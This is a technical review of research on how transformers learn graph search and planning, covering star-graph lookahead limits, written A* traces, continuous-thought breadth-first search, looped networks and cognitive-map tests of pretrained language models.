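The researchers also trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first vertex. The model still guessed, even though this task offers no shortcut. The first step is therefore not learnable on its own, and the shortcut uses up the supervision that could have made it learnable.

Bachmann and Nagarajan took this as evidence against next-token training in general. They conjectured, but did not test, that a model trained on novels could similarly fail to plan a plot twist, because it could predict the resolution from the preceding events without learning that the author had to plan those events around the resolution.

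### Whether next-token training is to blame

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure in small models and then simplified the task to find its cause. Every run succeeded on graphs with up to five chains when the goal came before the graph and the edges of each chain were kept together and in order. This is weak evidence of search because, in that layout, the right first vertex is always the same number of positions before the end of its chain, so the model can find it by counting.

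Overfitting was part of the problem. With two chains of four vertices and 100 possible labels, there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations of graph and goal. A training set of a few million will almost never include the same graph with two different goals, so a model can fit the data through coincidences between labels. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with other goals to the training data. This reduced the overfitting, but ordinary language models, which have a causal mask throughout, still failed whenever the edges were fully shuffled.

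Models without the mask did better. The larger version, trained to fill in randomly hidden vertices of the path, succeeded in 91% to 100% of runs, depending on the number of chains. It differed from an ordinary language model in both its mask and its training, so the result does not show which difference mattered more. A third type of model reads the graph without a mask but is trained to write the path with teacher forcing. It succeeded in some runs, including 45% of those with three chains, so teacher forcing does not make the task impossible.

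Frydenlund's follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got ordinary language models to learn the task. Its eight-layer models trained on 100 million newly generated graphs, which ruled out memorisation. They still failed on the unmodified task, even with only nine vertices. But each of several small changes made the task learnable, at least on small graphs:

- listing the edges of each chain in order, though mixed with the edges of other chains
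- hiding some of the earlier vertices or replacing them with random ones
- training the model to rank all the remaining vertices of the path at each step
- training on certain branching trees and testing on star graphs
- mixing chains of different lengths
- naming any vertex on the correct chain as the goal, instead of always the last one

Changing the goal is especially informative because the model can still use the shortcut of copying every vertex after the first. In the two-chain graph, finding the first vertex, 2, takes only one step back when the prompt names vertex 3 as the goal and two when it names vertex 4, so training now includes easier versions of the same problem. Another group had tried this and reported that it failed. They could easily have missed the effect, because only 3 of 20 runs succeeded when Frydenlund returned to the original set-up, with a fixed dataset, 100 labels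 and the goal after the graph.

The shortcut is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the failure, since models fail without it when they train on the first vertex alone and can succeed with it when the goals vary. Frydenlund concludes that a model needs training examples that break the search into smaller pieces, but does not explain why they are necessary. None of the changes kept working as the chains became longer or more numerous.

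In one of Frydenlund's experiments, the model had to list the first and last vertex of every chain, sorted by label, before writing the path. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The other models typically found the right first vertex to list but could not name the last vertex of the same chain. Finding that last vertex only requires following one chain to its end, not choosing between branches, so the hard part seems to be linking several edges in a single forward pass.

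Two studies from 2026 fit this account. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, next-token training again failed on star graphs with two chains, while training the model to predict several tokens ahead improved with more data. On a binary-tree task designed to block the shortcut, next-token training began to work, but multi-token training still worked better. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* tested models that fill in hidden tokens in any order, so they can write the path backwards from the goal. These models could solve star graphs with five chains, where left-to-right models stayed at about 20%, but their training was unstable. Runs that did not find the backward order early could end up guessing forwards.

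Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models that could find the first step in huge star graphs stored in their weights. They too attribute the failure on graphs given in the prompt to optimisation under next-token training.

### Training on one lookahead at a time

Xu and colleagues tested what a model can learn without easier examples. They asked only for the first vertex, so the model had no later path to copy, and they trained a fresh copy of each model for every combination of lookahead and number of chains. The only training signal was whether the first vertex was right.

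Guessing is right half the time with two chains but only a tenth of the time with ten, so the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score. For k chains it is

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.40 with two chains and 0.67 with ten.

The tests used graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 chains. A model counts as capable of a given lookahead if it beats chance for at least one of these chain counts. A guessing model would pass a single test less than once in 100,000 times, but a passing model's margin above chance can be small. The tests left out a lookahead of 2, where the answer is the goal's neighbour. The number of steps back from the goal is one less than the lookahead, so a lookahead of 3 requires two steps.

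| Model | Training graphs per setting | Longest lookahead learned | Numbers of chains solved at that lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | All five |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | All five |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The researchers trained the small transformer from scratch. It has eight layers, one attention head per layer and 1.6 million parameters. The others are pretrained language models that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, on the new task. Skill was at least 0.96 in every setting the table counts as solved, and every model fell to about chance one step further.

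Giving the small transformer 16 or 32 layers, more heads, or wider vectors did not help it reach a lookahead of 4. Some of these changes made it worse at a lookahead of 3. For example, with eight heads or vectors four times as wide, it no longer learned graphs with five chains.

Xu and colleagues contrast their small model's success with the complete failure in the earlier study, but the two sets of results agree where they overlap. The shortest chains that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested have a lookahead of 4, and the small transformer fails at that lookahead too. Bachmann and Nagarajan had also noted that very short paths might be learnable because there are few combinations of operations to search through.

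### Two stages of training

Training usually went through two stages. The model first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which brought its accuracy to chance. Its accuracy then either jumped to nearly perfect or stayed at chance on new graphs while the model memorised the training graphs. Saparov and colleagues saw similar plateaus.

The small transformer failed on ten chains because it never completed the first stage, so it did worse than guessing among the start's neighbours. The language models always completed the first stage and failed only in the second. Larger models could therefore handle many more chains but only slightly longer ones. The total number of vertices does not explain this, since GPT-4o learned graphs of 51 vertices with ten chains and a lookahead of 5, but not graphs of 13 vertices with two chains and a lookahead of 6.

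The exact limits in the table are uncertain. GPT-4o learned a lookahead of 5 with two, three, five and ten chains but scored at chance with four. Qwen3-32B learned it with four and five chains but not with two. Nothing about the task makes four chains harder than both three and five, so random variation between training runs is a likely cause. If so, more runs at a lookahead of 6 might occasionally succeed.

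The amount of training data also varied. GPT-4o trained on only 100 graphs per setting, for ten passes, because of the cost. Xu and colleagues say more data might raise its limit but think this unlikely, because the failures are so abrupt and the open models also failed with larger datasets. However, the 32-billion-parameter models had only 2,000 graphs, one fiftieth as many as the small transformer. The larger models therefore reached the lookaheads in the table with far less task-specific training, and these results are only weak evidence of how far they could go with more.

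### GPT-5.4 with examples in the prompt

OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so the researchers tested it through prompts, with reasoning turned off so that it had to answer immediately. Given three solved examples with the same lookahead and number of chains, it beat chance up to a lookahead of 7. Its average skill was 0.82 at a lookahead of 5 and 0.63 at 6, and it failed at 8. These scores are not directly comparable with the nearly perfect scores that the fine-tuned models achieved at their limits.

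Without examples, GPT-5.4 met the strict threshold only up to a lookahead of 5. At a lookahead of 6, its skill was between 0.10 and 0.23 for all five numbers of chains, but no single score passed, partly because each test used just 100 graphs. A model that was guessing would be very unlikely to get five such scores, so the threshold probably understates GPT-5.4's ability here.

Xu and colleagues treat 7 as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could learn through fine-tuning, since fine-tuning did at least as well as examples in the prompt for every model they tested both ways. This result does not show what the model could discover from first steps alone, because its pretraining data may have included many worked path-finding problems of varying difficulty, and three examples can lead a model to use a method it has already learned.

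### Using a method beyond the training range

A model that cannot learn a lookahead directly may still handle it after learning a shorter one. For each language model, Xu and colleagues took the copy trained on the hardest setting the model had nearly perfected and tested it on lookaheads from 3 to 10. Qwen3-32B, trained only on a lookahead of 5, stayed above chance up to 8. The study's abstract gives 8 as the overall limit, but the study also describes GPT-4o as staying above chance four steps beyond its training lookahead of 5, which implies a limit of 9. Copies of the same models trained directly on a lookahead of 6 did no better than guessing.

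The model can therefore look further ahead than training teaches it to. To discover the method at a lookahead of 6, it must get all the steps working together before any of them improves its answers. Once a model has discovered the method on shorter chains, longer ones mostly require repeating the same step more times.

The mistakes on longer chains suggest that this step involves tracing back from the goal. Many of the wrong answers were vertices on the correct chain but too close to the goal. In the two-chain graph with goal 9, this would mean answering 3 or 4 instead of 2. A model would make this mistake if it traced back from the goal and stopped too early, but not if it merely guessed a neighbour of the start. Models still in the guessing stage never showed this pattern. For some models, these errors pushed accuracy well below what they would have achieved by picking a random neighbour.

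On-path errors made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes, but this model may have learned a fixed rule of stepping back twice instead of a general method. It trained on a lookahead of 3, which always takes exactly two steps back, and it did not generalise to 4. The fixed rule would produce both results. The models trained on longer lookaheads cannot have relied on a fixed number of steps, because they were also nearly perfect on shorter chains. On-path errors made up a smaller share of the more capable models' mistakes, and Xu and colleagues suspect that these models combine several methods.

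The small transformer's attention patterns also suggest backtracking, but only on graphs with three or more chains. With two chains, attention was split evenly between the branches whether the model succeeded or failed. The researchers suggest that the model could follow one branch and choose the other if the goal was not there. They did not change the attention to see whether the answer changed, so the evidence is indirect. They also did not examine the language models' attention, so the only evidence of backtracking in those models comes from their errors.

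### Writing the steps out

As a control, Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out the path backward from the goal to the first vertex. The language models learned this in about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even at a lookahead of 20. Each written vertex needs only one lookup, and training rewards every lookup separately. The small transformer also improved greatly, but it still failed in a few settings with five or ten chains.

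The researchers then trained the small transformer to do without the written steps by removing them one at a time, starting from the goal. With two chains, it solved a lookahead of 6 in a single forward pass with almost perfect accuracy, but failed completely at 7. A network of this size can therefore represent a search twice as long as the one it discovers by itself. With three or more chains, however, it got no further than a lookahead of 3. Teaching the method step by step spares the small network from having to discover it, but the network also seems to have trouble carrying it out on larger graphs.

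### Why the results differ so much

Transformers fail completely in some of these studies and look dozens or hundreds of steps ahead in others. The range of lookaheads in the training data accounts for much of the difference:

| Study | Lookaheads in training | Required output | Lookahead reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and Nagarajan | One at a time, 4 or more | Whole path | None above chance with standard training |
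| Xu and colleagues | One at a time, 3 or more | First vertex | 3 to 5 after training |
| Saparov and colleagues | 1 to 20, mixed | Next vertex | 20 |
| Huang and colleagues | Limit raised gradually | Next step of a proof | 256 |

If every training graph has a lookahead of 6, a model that can step back two edges chooses the first vertex no better than one that cannot step back at all. With a balanced mixture of lookaheads, each additional edge the model can step back improves its choices.

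Saparov's group also removed the causal mask in its main experiments, which Frydenlund's results suggest makes star graphs easier to learn. But the mask cannot be the main reason for the limit of five, because Qwen3-0.6B, which Huang and colleagues trained up to a lookahead of 256, has a causal mask. Their hardest problems also closely resemble star graphs, with a correct chain and a wrong chain of equal length from the same starting point. Qwen3-0.6B is less than a fiftieth the size of Qwen3-32B, which reached a lookahead of only 5 when it trained on one lookahead at a time.

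Training often succeeded with all the lookaheads mixed from the start, without a gradual increase. For maximum lookaheads between 96 and 128, Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy either way, though mixing took 1.25 to 2.27 times as much compute. Mixed training stalled only at a maximum of 256. More branches again made the task harder. With the same compute, gradual training reached a lookahead of 128 when the hardest problems had two branches, 72 with three, and 64 with four.

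Even the gradual method may have a limit. Huang and colleagues found that progress slowed as training continued, and they fitted a curve that levels off at a maximum lookahead for each model. In the Pythia family of language models, which differ mainly in size, the estimated maximum was 51 for the model with 410 million parameters, 82 for 1.4 billion and 235 for 2.8 billion. The exact values are uncertain because they are extrapolated, but they suggest that size helps considerably when training builds up the method in small steps. Xu and colleagues found only small gains from size without such steps.

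Pretraining also helps. With equal compute, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a lookahead of 63 when it started from pretrained weights and 23 when it started from random ones. Even 23 is far beyond the limit of 3 for the small transformer in the depth-ceiling study, so gradually increasing the difficulty can help without pretraining.

### Models newer than GPT-5.4

Xu and colleagues published their study in April 2026, and no star-graph results for newer models seem to have appeared since. The closest evidence comes from tests in which models answer a wide range of questions without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 and rates each question by how long a person would need to solve it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the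 time.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's time horizon without chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra scored so close to the maximum on the test suite. Before testing Astra, the researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require many sequential steps, including chains of lookups.

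These tests do not measure lookahead in a graph, and a task that takes a person a long time may require few sequential steps from a model. But star graphs require chains of lookups, so Astra would probably get past the seven steps that GPT-5.4 managed. That matters for Xu and colleagues' hope that models must write out complex plans where people can read them, which they based partly on GPT-5.4's limit. A high score would still not show that Astra could discover the method from first steps alone, since its earlier training may have taught it to chain lookups. Testing that would require fine-tuning it on a single lookahead that it cannot already handle.

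## Search spread over many steps: written traces, continuous thoughts and repeated layers

A model that cannot finish a search in one forward pass can spread it over many. It can write the steps as tokens, feed its internal vectors back in as input, or run the same layers repeatedly. These methods differ in what they pass from one step to the next, and so in how much of the search a person can read.

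### Depth-first search as a written trace

On star graphs, language models easily learned to write a 20-step path backwards from the goal, because each step back leads to only one possible node. In most graphs, a written search also has to record dead ends and backtrack from them.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* tests two versions of step-by-step search. In one, the prompt contains the graph and the vertices that a depth-first search has visited so far, and the model predicts the next vertex. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger models needed fewer examples, but the extra computation per example cancelled the advantage.

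The other version, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The model first selects a visited vertex that still has an unvisited child, then names one of that vertex's unvisited children. On large graphs, four-layer models did well at selecting the vertex but poorly at naming the child. Larger models again did no better on graphs of up to 45 vertices.

Naming a child should be easy, since the model only has to find an edge that leaves the selected vertex and check that the vertex at the other end is new. Ma and Sojoudi studied how large a transformer has to be to do this. They measured size as the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision. This product is the number of bits that attention in one layer can deliver to a single position.

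One layer is inefficient because the last position reads each edge's target token before that token has received the label of the source token preceding it in the prompt. The last position therefore can't pick out the right target and has to take in information about all of them. A dense graph with N vertices has on the order of N² edges, and Ma and Sojoudi prove that the size of a single layer must grow at least that fast.

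With two layers, a size of about N log N is enough for an entire depth-first search. The first layer copies each token's label to the next position, which joins the ends of each edge and links each move in the trace to the one before. The second layer has two heads:

- The forward head adds a score c₁ to every child of the current vertex and subtracts c₁ from every vertex already in the trace.
- The backtracking head looks up all moves into and out of the current vertex. Each trip to a child and back cancels out, which leaves a smaller score c₂ on the vertex from which the search first arrived.

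Suppose the search in the two-chain graph has taken the wrong branch to vertex 17 and returned to 16. Vertex 17 is already in the trace, so the forward head gives it no positive score. The moves from 16 to 17 and back cancel, so only the arrival from 15 counts, and the model writes 15. The complete trace has 24 moves: eight down the wrong chain, eight back and eight to the goal.

Extra layers can shorten such traces by letting the model look ahead before each move. The six-layer version has a horizon of 9 edges and goes straight to vertex 2. With five layers the horizon is only 5, so the choice at the fork depends on the arbitrary labels, and the model may still write all 24 moves. The model checks only whether the goal is within reach, so the path it finds may not be the shortest.

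Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient training finds the two-layer method when the training data are relabelled copies of one small graph, where the search visits each child of a vertex in turn and returns to the vertex after each visit. The trained model then works on every directed graph with the same number of vertices. However, Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and what the heads in the second layer copy, so training changes only the attention patterns of those heads. The result also depends on the starting weights, because from one uniform starting point the backtracking head may never become active.

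One experiment with 16 vertices tested the model on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. The hardest states were those where the current vertex had an edge back to the vertex the search came from. The model needed about 500 times as much training to get all of these right as it needed for the rest.

Two layers are therefore enough for the operation that Saparov's four-layer models did poorly on, so a lack of layers cannot explain their poor performance. The more likely cause is training, as with search in a single forward pass.

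### Training on A* traces

A* explores a graph more selectively than depth-first search. It always expands the vertex with the lowest sum of distance travelled from the start and estimated distance to the goal. In a maze, the estimate can be the number of steps that would remain if there were no walls.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A**, turned runs of this algorithm into training text. The word "create" adds a cell to the list of candidates, and "close" marks the cell that the algorithm expands next. For a tiny maze with its start at (0,0) and its goal at (2,0), the trace and the path could be:

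```
create 0 0 c0 c2
close  0 0 c0 c2
create 1 0 c1 c1
create 0 1 c1 c3
close  1 0 c1 c1
create 2 0 c2 c0
close  2 0 c2 c0
plan 0 0   plan 1 0   plan 2 0
```

The last two numbers in each line of the trace are the cost so far and the estimate. The algorithm considers (0,1) but never expands it, because 1 + 3 is more than 1 + 1. The text contains everything the algorithm needs to continue, so a person can check every step.

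With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, models trained on these traces did much better than models trained on paths alone, even when the path-only models were far larger. The trace-trained models wrote thousands of tokens without a mistake on more than 90% of the test mazes. Part of their advantage may come from next-token prediction working poorly without traces. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) trained a model without traces to predict several steps ahead, and it solved 85.5% of 30-by-30 mazes, compared with 13.3% for a larger path-only model trained to predict the next token.

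The benefit was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Among models with 175 million parameters, those trained on traces found an optimal solution to 93.2% of 200 test puzzles, compared with 90.0% for those trained without traces. But the models trained without traces solved slightly more puzzles when suboptimal solutions were also counted.

Lehnert and colleagues then shortened the traces. Their 45-million-parameter model generated 32 traces for each training puzzle, and they fine-tuned it on the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the puzzles optimally with traces 26.8% shorter than those of A*. But they checked only the solution when selecting traces, so a shorter trace was not necessarily a valid search.

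Length is also the main practical limit, since a trace can grow exponentially with the length of the optimal path.

### Does the content of the trace matter?

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) built a program that replays a written A* trace and rejects it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that the trace never created. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells.

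On mazes like those in training, traces and answers mostly agreed. For the model trained on mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths followed a valid trace. The agreement weakened on harder mazes. In a test with a smaller training set, accuracy fell from 67.8% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 16.2% on the hardest group, whose A* traces were longer than any in training. Only 51.8% of the correct paths in that group followed a valid trace.

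The researchers then gave each training maze the trace of a different maze, followed by its own correct path. A model trained this way writes what looks like an A* search, but the search has nothing to do with the maze in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of mazes each model solved:

| Training mazes | Text before the path | Mazes without loops | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
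| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Correct trace | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped trace | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct trace | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped trace | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well in every column as models trained on correct traces. On one other kind of maze without loops, training on correct traces worked slightly better. Fine-tuning a pretrained eight-billion-parameter model gave broadly similar results.

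A swapped trace cannot help by guiding the search. In *Position* (2025), the same group suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the traces mean. That would fit the group's finding that swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them restored it. Another possibility is that the model works out the route in its internal vectors while it writes, and uses the trace as extra space. Two large language models use rows of dots in this way, but Valmeekam and colleagues did not look inside their own models to check.

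The models trained on correct traces may still have used the traces they wrote, since most of these were valid on familiar mazes. But a trace that looks like a search is not good evidence of how a model found its answer. Reinforcement learning did not reliably make traces more valid. It raised the random-wall model's accuracy on the kind of maze it was trained on from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

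Trace length was also an unreliable guide to how much searching a maze required. For the model trained on mazes without loops, the rank correlation between the lengths of its traces and of the real A* traces was 0.98 on mazes of the same kind, but 0.02 on mazes with random walls.

Other studies have looked for ways to make written searches work on larger problems. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that models trained on both depth-first traces and shortest paths did better on larger mazes than models trained on the traces alone. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) attribute the difficulty with larger problems to the growing text. Their transformer runs in a loop with an external stack and reads only the top entry at each step, so its input stays about the same length. It can carry out depth-first search in mazes without loops. A person can read the stack.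 Because the stack also stores the state of the search, the model has to learn only the individual steps.

### A whole frontier in one vector

In a written trace, the model writes one vertex at a time. In chain of continuous thought, or Coconut, the model appends its last layer's output vector to the input at each step, as if it were a token embedding, instead of choosing a token. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can use these vectors to run a breadth-first search.

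The model receives a directed graph, a start and two candidate vertices, and has to say which candidate the start can reach. Let V_c be the set of vertices within c steps of the start, and let u_v be the embedding of vertex v. In the construction, the vector after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ(v in V_c) u_v

The embeddings are perpendicular to each other, so the dot product of t_c and u_v is positive if v is in the set and zero otherwise. In the two-chain graph, the vector after one step is an equal mixture of vertices 1, 2 and 10. After eight steps it contains all seventeen vertices, each with a weight of about 0.24, and a candidate from a separate piece of the graph would still have a weight of zero.

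The first layer copies both ends of each edge to a marker that follows it. In the second layer, the current vector attends to the edges whose source is already in the mixture and adds their targets. A feed-forward network then removes weak noise and makes the weights equal again. At the end, the model compares how strongly the two candidates appear in the last vector.

With continuous thoughts, the number of steps only has to match the graph's diameter D. The best earlier result that Zhu and colleagues cite for written steps with a fixed number of layers needs on the order of n² steps for n vertices. Ma and Sojoudi's construction narrows this gap by writing out a depth-first search, which makes at most 2(n−1) moves because it enters each vertex other than the start at most once and backs out of it at most once. On a graph with 1,000 vertices and a diameter of 10, the search could take up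 to 1,998 written steps, while continuous thoughts would need 10. On a single long chain, the two methods need similar numbers of steps. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether written steps must be slower.

A two-layer model trained on questions that take three or four steps was almost always right with continuous thoughts. The same model scored about 75% with written steps or no steps, where guessing gives 50%. A twelve-layer model with written steps reached 83%. However, the written steps contained only the correct path, with no exploration or backtracking, so the model still had to choose the first step without searching. A model trained on depth-first search traces would be a fairer comparison.

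The trained model's vectors resemble the construction, but they weight vertices unequally. Vertices reachable within c steps match the current vector much better than the others do. Those on the frontier, exactly c steps away, match it better still, and vertices on the correct path match it best. The evidence comes from attention patterns and dot products. The researchers did not test whether editing a vector changed the answer.

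Training produces such mixtures even though each example shows only one path. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how strongly the model attends to edges that leave vertices it has already reached. If this attention is too weak, the model cannot expand the search. If it is too strong, vertices with many incoming edges crowd out the rest, and the model may lose the correct path. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, training first increases the attention strength and then keeps it bounded, so several branches survive with similar weights. In Ma and Sojoudi's model, which has to commit to one vertex at a time, the corresponding strength keeps growing logarithmically with training time.

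The proof covers a simplified model with linear attention. It assumes that the first layer already copies the ends of each edge and that all earlier vectors are perfect mixtures.

Continuous thoughts are harder to follow than a written trace. Someone with access to the model's internals can recover the frontier by comparing each vector with the vertex embeddings, at least when every vertex has its own token. But a single vector does not record how the search reached each vertex, so they would have to reconstruct the route from the earlier vectors and the list of edges. The construction also needs vectors about as long as the vocabulary, and the experiments do not show how well a trained model keeps the vertices in a large frontier distinct over dozens of steps.

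### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes its internal vectors through the same layers several times before it answers. Because every round uses the same weights, the model has to learn the search routine only once, and the number of rounds can grow with the graph.

Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Memory Machines*, compared recurrent networks with an ordinary transformer on 39-by-39 mazes. Their own network has a transformer inside its loop, which updates a short-term and a long-term memory in every round. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs:

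| Network | Kept between steps | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No recurrent state | 0.7% ± 0.5 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | Compact internal state | 2.7% ± 1.7 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | External table of memory | 13.8% ± 2.5 |
| Continuous Thought Machine | Recent activity of each neuron | 37.4% ± 38.7 |
| Continuous Memory Machine | Recent activity and long-term memory | 61.6% ± 35.0 |

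Recurrence alone is not enough, because the LSTM did hardly better than the transformer. What the network keeps between steps seems to matter more. A version of the Continuous Memory Machine with an LSTM at its core solved only 2.1% of the mazes, despite having the same long-term memory. Without the long-term memory, the original design still solved 43.8%, but with a standard deviation of 42.5 points. Results vary so much between runs that three are too few to rank the best networks.

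More rounds also help only if the network can keep a finished answer intact. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) tested this on a recurrent convolutional network, a type of image-processing network, trained on 9-by-9 mazes. The network's prediction for a pixel last changed after an average of 6.2 rounds on 32 9-by-9 test mazes, and 19.7 rounds on 33-by-33 mazes. It solved all the 9-by-9 test mazes by round 25, and its answers were still correct at round 120.

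When the researchers froze each pixel's internal state as soon as its prediction had settled, the network solved none of the small mazes. The rest of the computation may depend on these states continuing to change after the predictions settle. But freezing a pixel's state did not fully fix its prediction, because the output layers also draw on neighbouring pixels. Predictions still changed for about 2.9% of the frozen pixels, and a few wrong pixels can make the whole solution wrong.

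Too few rounds can also distort what a looped model learns, as in the model of Yang and colleagues that drifted towards connecting everything.

How easily a person can follow a looped search depends on the network. In an example from Regan and colleagues, the Continuous Memory Machine's attention traces the path through the maze, which shows where the network attends but not why it rejects other branches. In the looped network that Rodrigues and Kang studied, probes could decode the walls, but there was no sign that the network used this information.

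## How pretrained language models navigate graphs described in text

Most of the models described so far were trained almost entirely on graphs. A pretrained language model learns mainly from ordinary text, and its prompt presents the graph as rooms joined by doors, people who know each other, or a maze drawn in characters. To find a path, the model could use the layout as a whole or reuse a route already given in the prompt. Psychologists have long studied the same distinction in animals.

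### Maps and memorised routes

In experiments by the psychologist Edward Tolman, rodents explored a maze that contained no reward. When a reward appeared later, they quickly found the shortest route to it. They had therefore learned the layout without a reward, contrary to the dominant behaviourist view that learning needs reinforcement. Tolman proposed that they had a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places connect, which lets an animal work out a route it has never taken.

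An animal that has memorised one good route behaves just like an animal with a map until something changes. Researchers therefore move the reward, block the usual way or open a new one. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, turned these tests into prompts for language models. One prompt describes a lobby and six rooms:

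```
lobby → room 1 → room 3 → room 5   (10 dollars)
lobby → room 2 → room 4 → room 6   (50 dollars)
```

To make the most money, the model should start with room 2. The prompt then adds one of several changes:

| Test | What changes | Best first room |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reward | Room 5 now holds 100 dollars | 1 |
| Changed connections | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | 1 |
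| Shortcut | A new door in the lobby leads to room 7, which leads straight to room 6 | 7 |
| Detour | The usual door to room 6 is blocked, but new rooms 7 and 8 lead there | 7 |

A model that only repeated its earlier answer would choose room 2 every time.

Training can influence whether a network learns a map or a set of routes. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on walks through grids. The version trained on random walks developed a map-like representation of the space, while those that learned to produce shortest paths depended at every layer on the directions in their input. As in Tolman's result, exploring without a goal led to more flexible knowledge.

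### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Momennejad's group tested eight language models on six graphs with 7 to 21 vertices. Two of the graphs were lines, one was a tree, and three consisted of dense clusters with few edges between them. The vertices could be rooms, people or objects. The original human experiments had used videos and images, so the prompts were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The table gives average scores for four of the models, where 1 is perfect:

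| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path of one step | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Path of two steps | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Path of three steps | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Changed reward | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Changed connections | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

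GPT-4 could nearly always name a neighbouring vertex, but its score fell to 0.55 when the path had three steps. It scored at least that well on all four tests of a cognitive map, so these averages do not show that a changed environment was harder than a slightly longer path. They are not strong evidence of a map either, since a guess between two rooms is right half the time. In a regression that controls for the model, the graph and the wording, Momennejad and colleagues estimate that each kind of change cut the odds of success to roughly a tenth, but the size of this effect varied widely between graphs.

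The models performed worst on the cluster graphs, where they invented edges, took needlessly long routes or went in loops. GPT-4 failed to find the shortest path to a vertex one cluster away in all 30 attempts at temperature 0, the least random setting. At higher temperatures it succeeded at most 10% of the time. However, the same models could list which vertices were connected.

Size alone does not explain these failures, since the models often did worse on a graph of 15 vertices in three clusters than on one of 16 vertices in four clusters, where more paths ran between the clusters. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the models did well on the small graphs because the prompt had already described every route from start to finish. After a change, the model only had to copy a route and alter one step. On the cluster graphs, the prompt described single connections, and the model had to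 assemble the route from them.

They conclude that these models had no built-in ability to plan, possibly because they did not understand the graph's structure. The evidence for the lack of planning ability is stronger than the evidence for that explanation. A model that can list the edges but cannot chain them may have all the information in a map and still be unable to search it. With an additional step-by-step prompt, GPT-4's score on the ordinary shortcut test rose from 0.56 to 1.00, but a similar prompt did not help when the shortcut was a teleportation portal.

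The researchers also described breadth-first or depth-first search to GPT-4 and suggested that it use the method. This helped GPT-4 count clusters and find paths within a cluster. For paths to the next cluster, only breadth-first search helped, and it helped only slightly and at a single temperature.

### Training a model to write out the search tree

Describing breadth-first search to a model may not be enough to make the model carry it out. In *How language models extrapolate outside the training data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned a language model on written searches. They used 50,000 text descriptions of grids up to 10 by 10 cells, each with exactly one valid path, and tested the model on grids up to 20 by 20.

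One version of the model wrote only the path. A second version first wrote the path backwards from the goal. A third wrote out a search tree, listing the possible moves from each cell and where each led, until it reached the goal, and then traced the path back. Only the third version generalized well to larger grids. It still succeeded more than 40% of the time at a complexity of 25 on the researchers' scale, although the most complex training grid scored 15.

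Writing the path backwards was enough on star graphs, but at a fork in a grid the model must choose a branch before writing anything about where the branches lead. A search tree includes dead ends as well as the path.

The success rate still declined gradually on larger problems, to just over 20% when the text was twice as long as any in training. Kim and colleagues also found that prompting alone did not make models produce such trees. By 2026, however, some commercial models wrote out searches of mazes without being told to.

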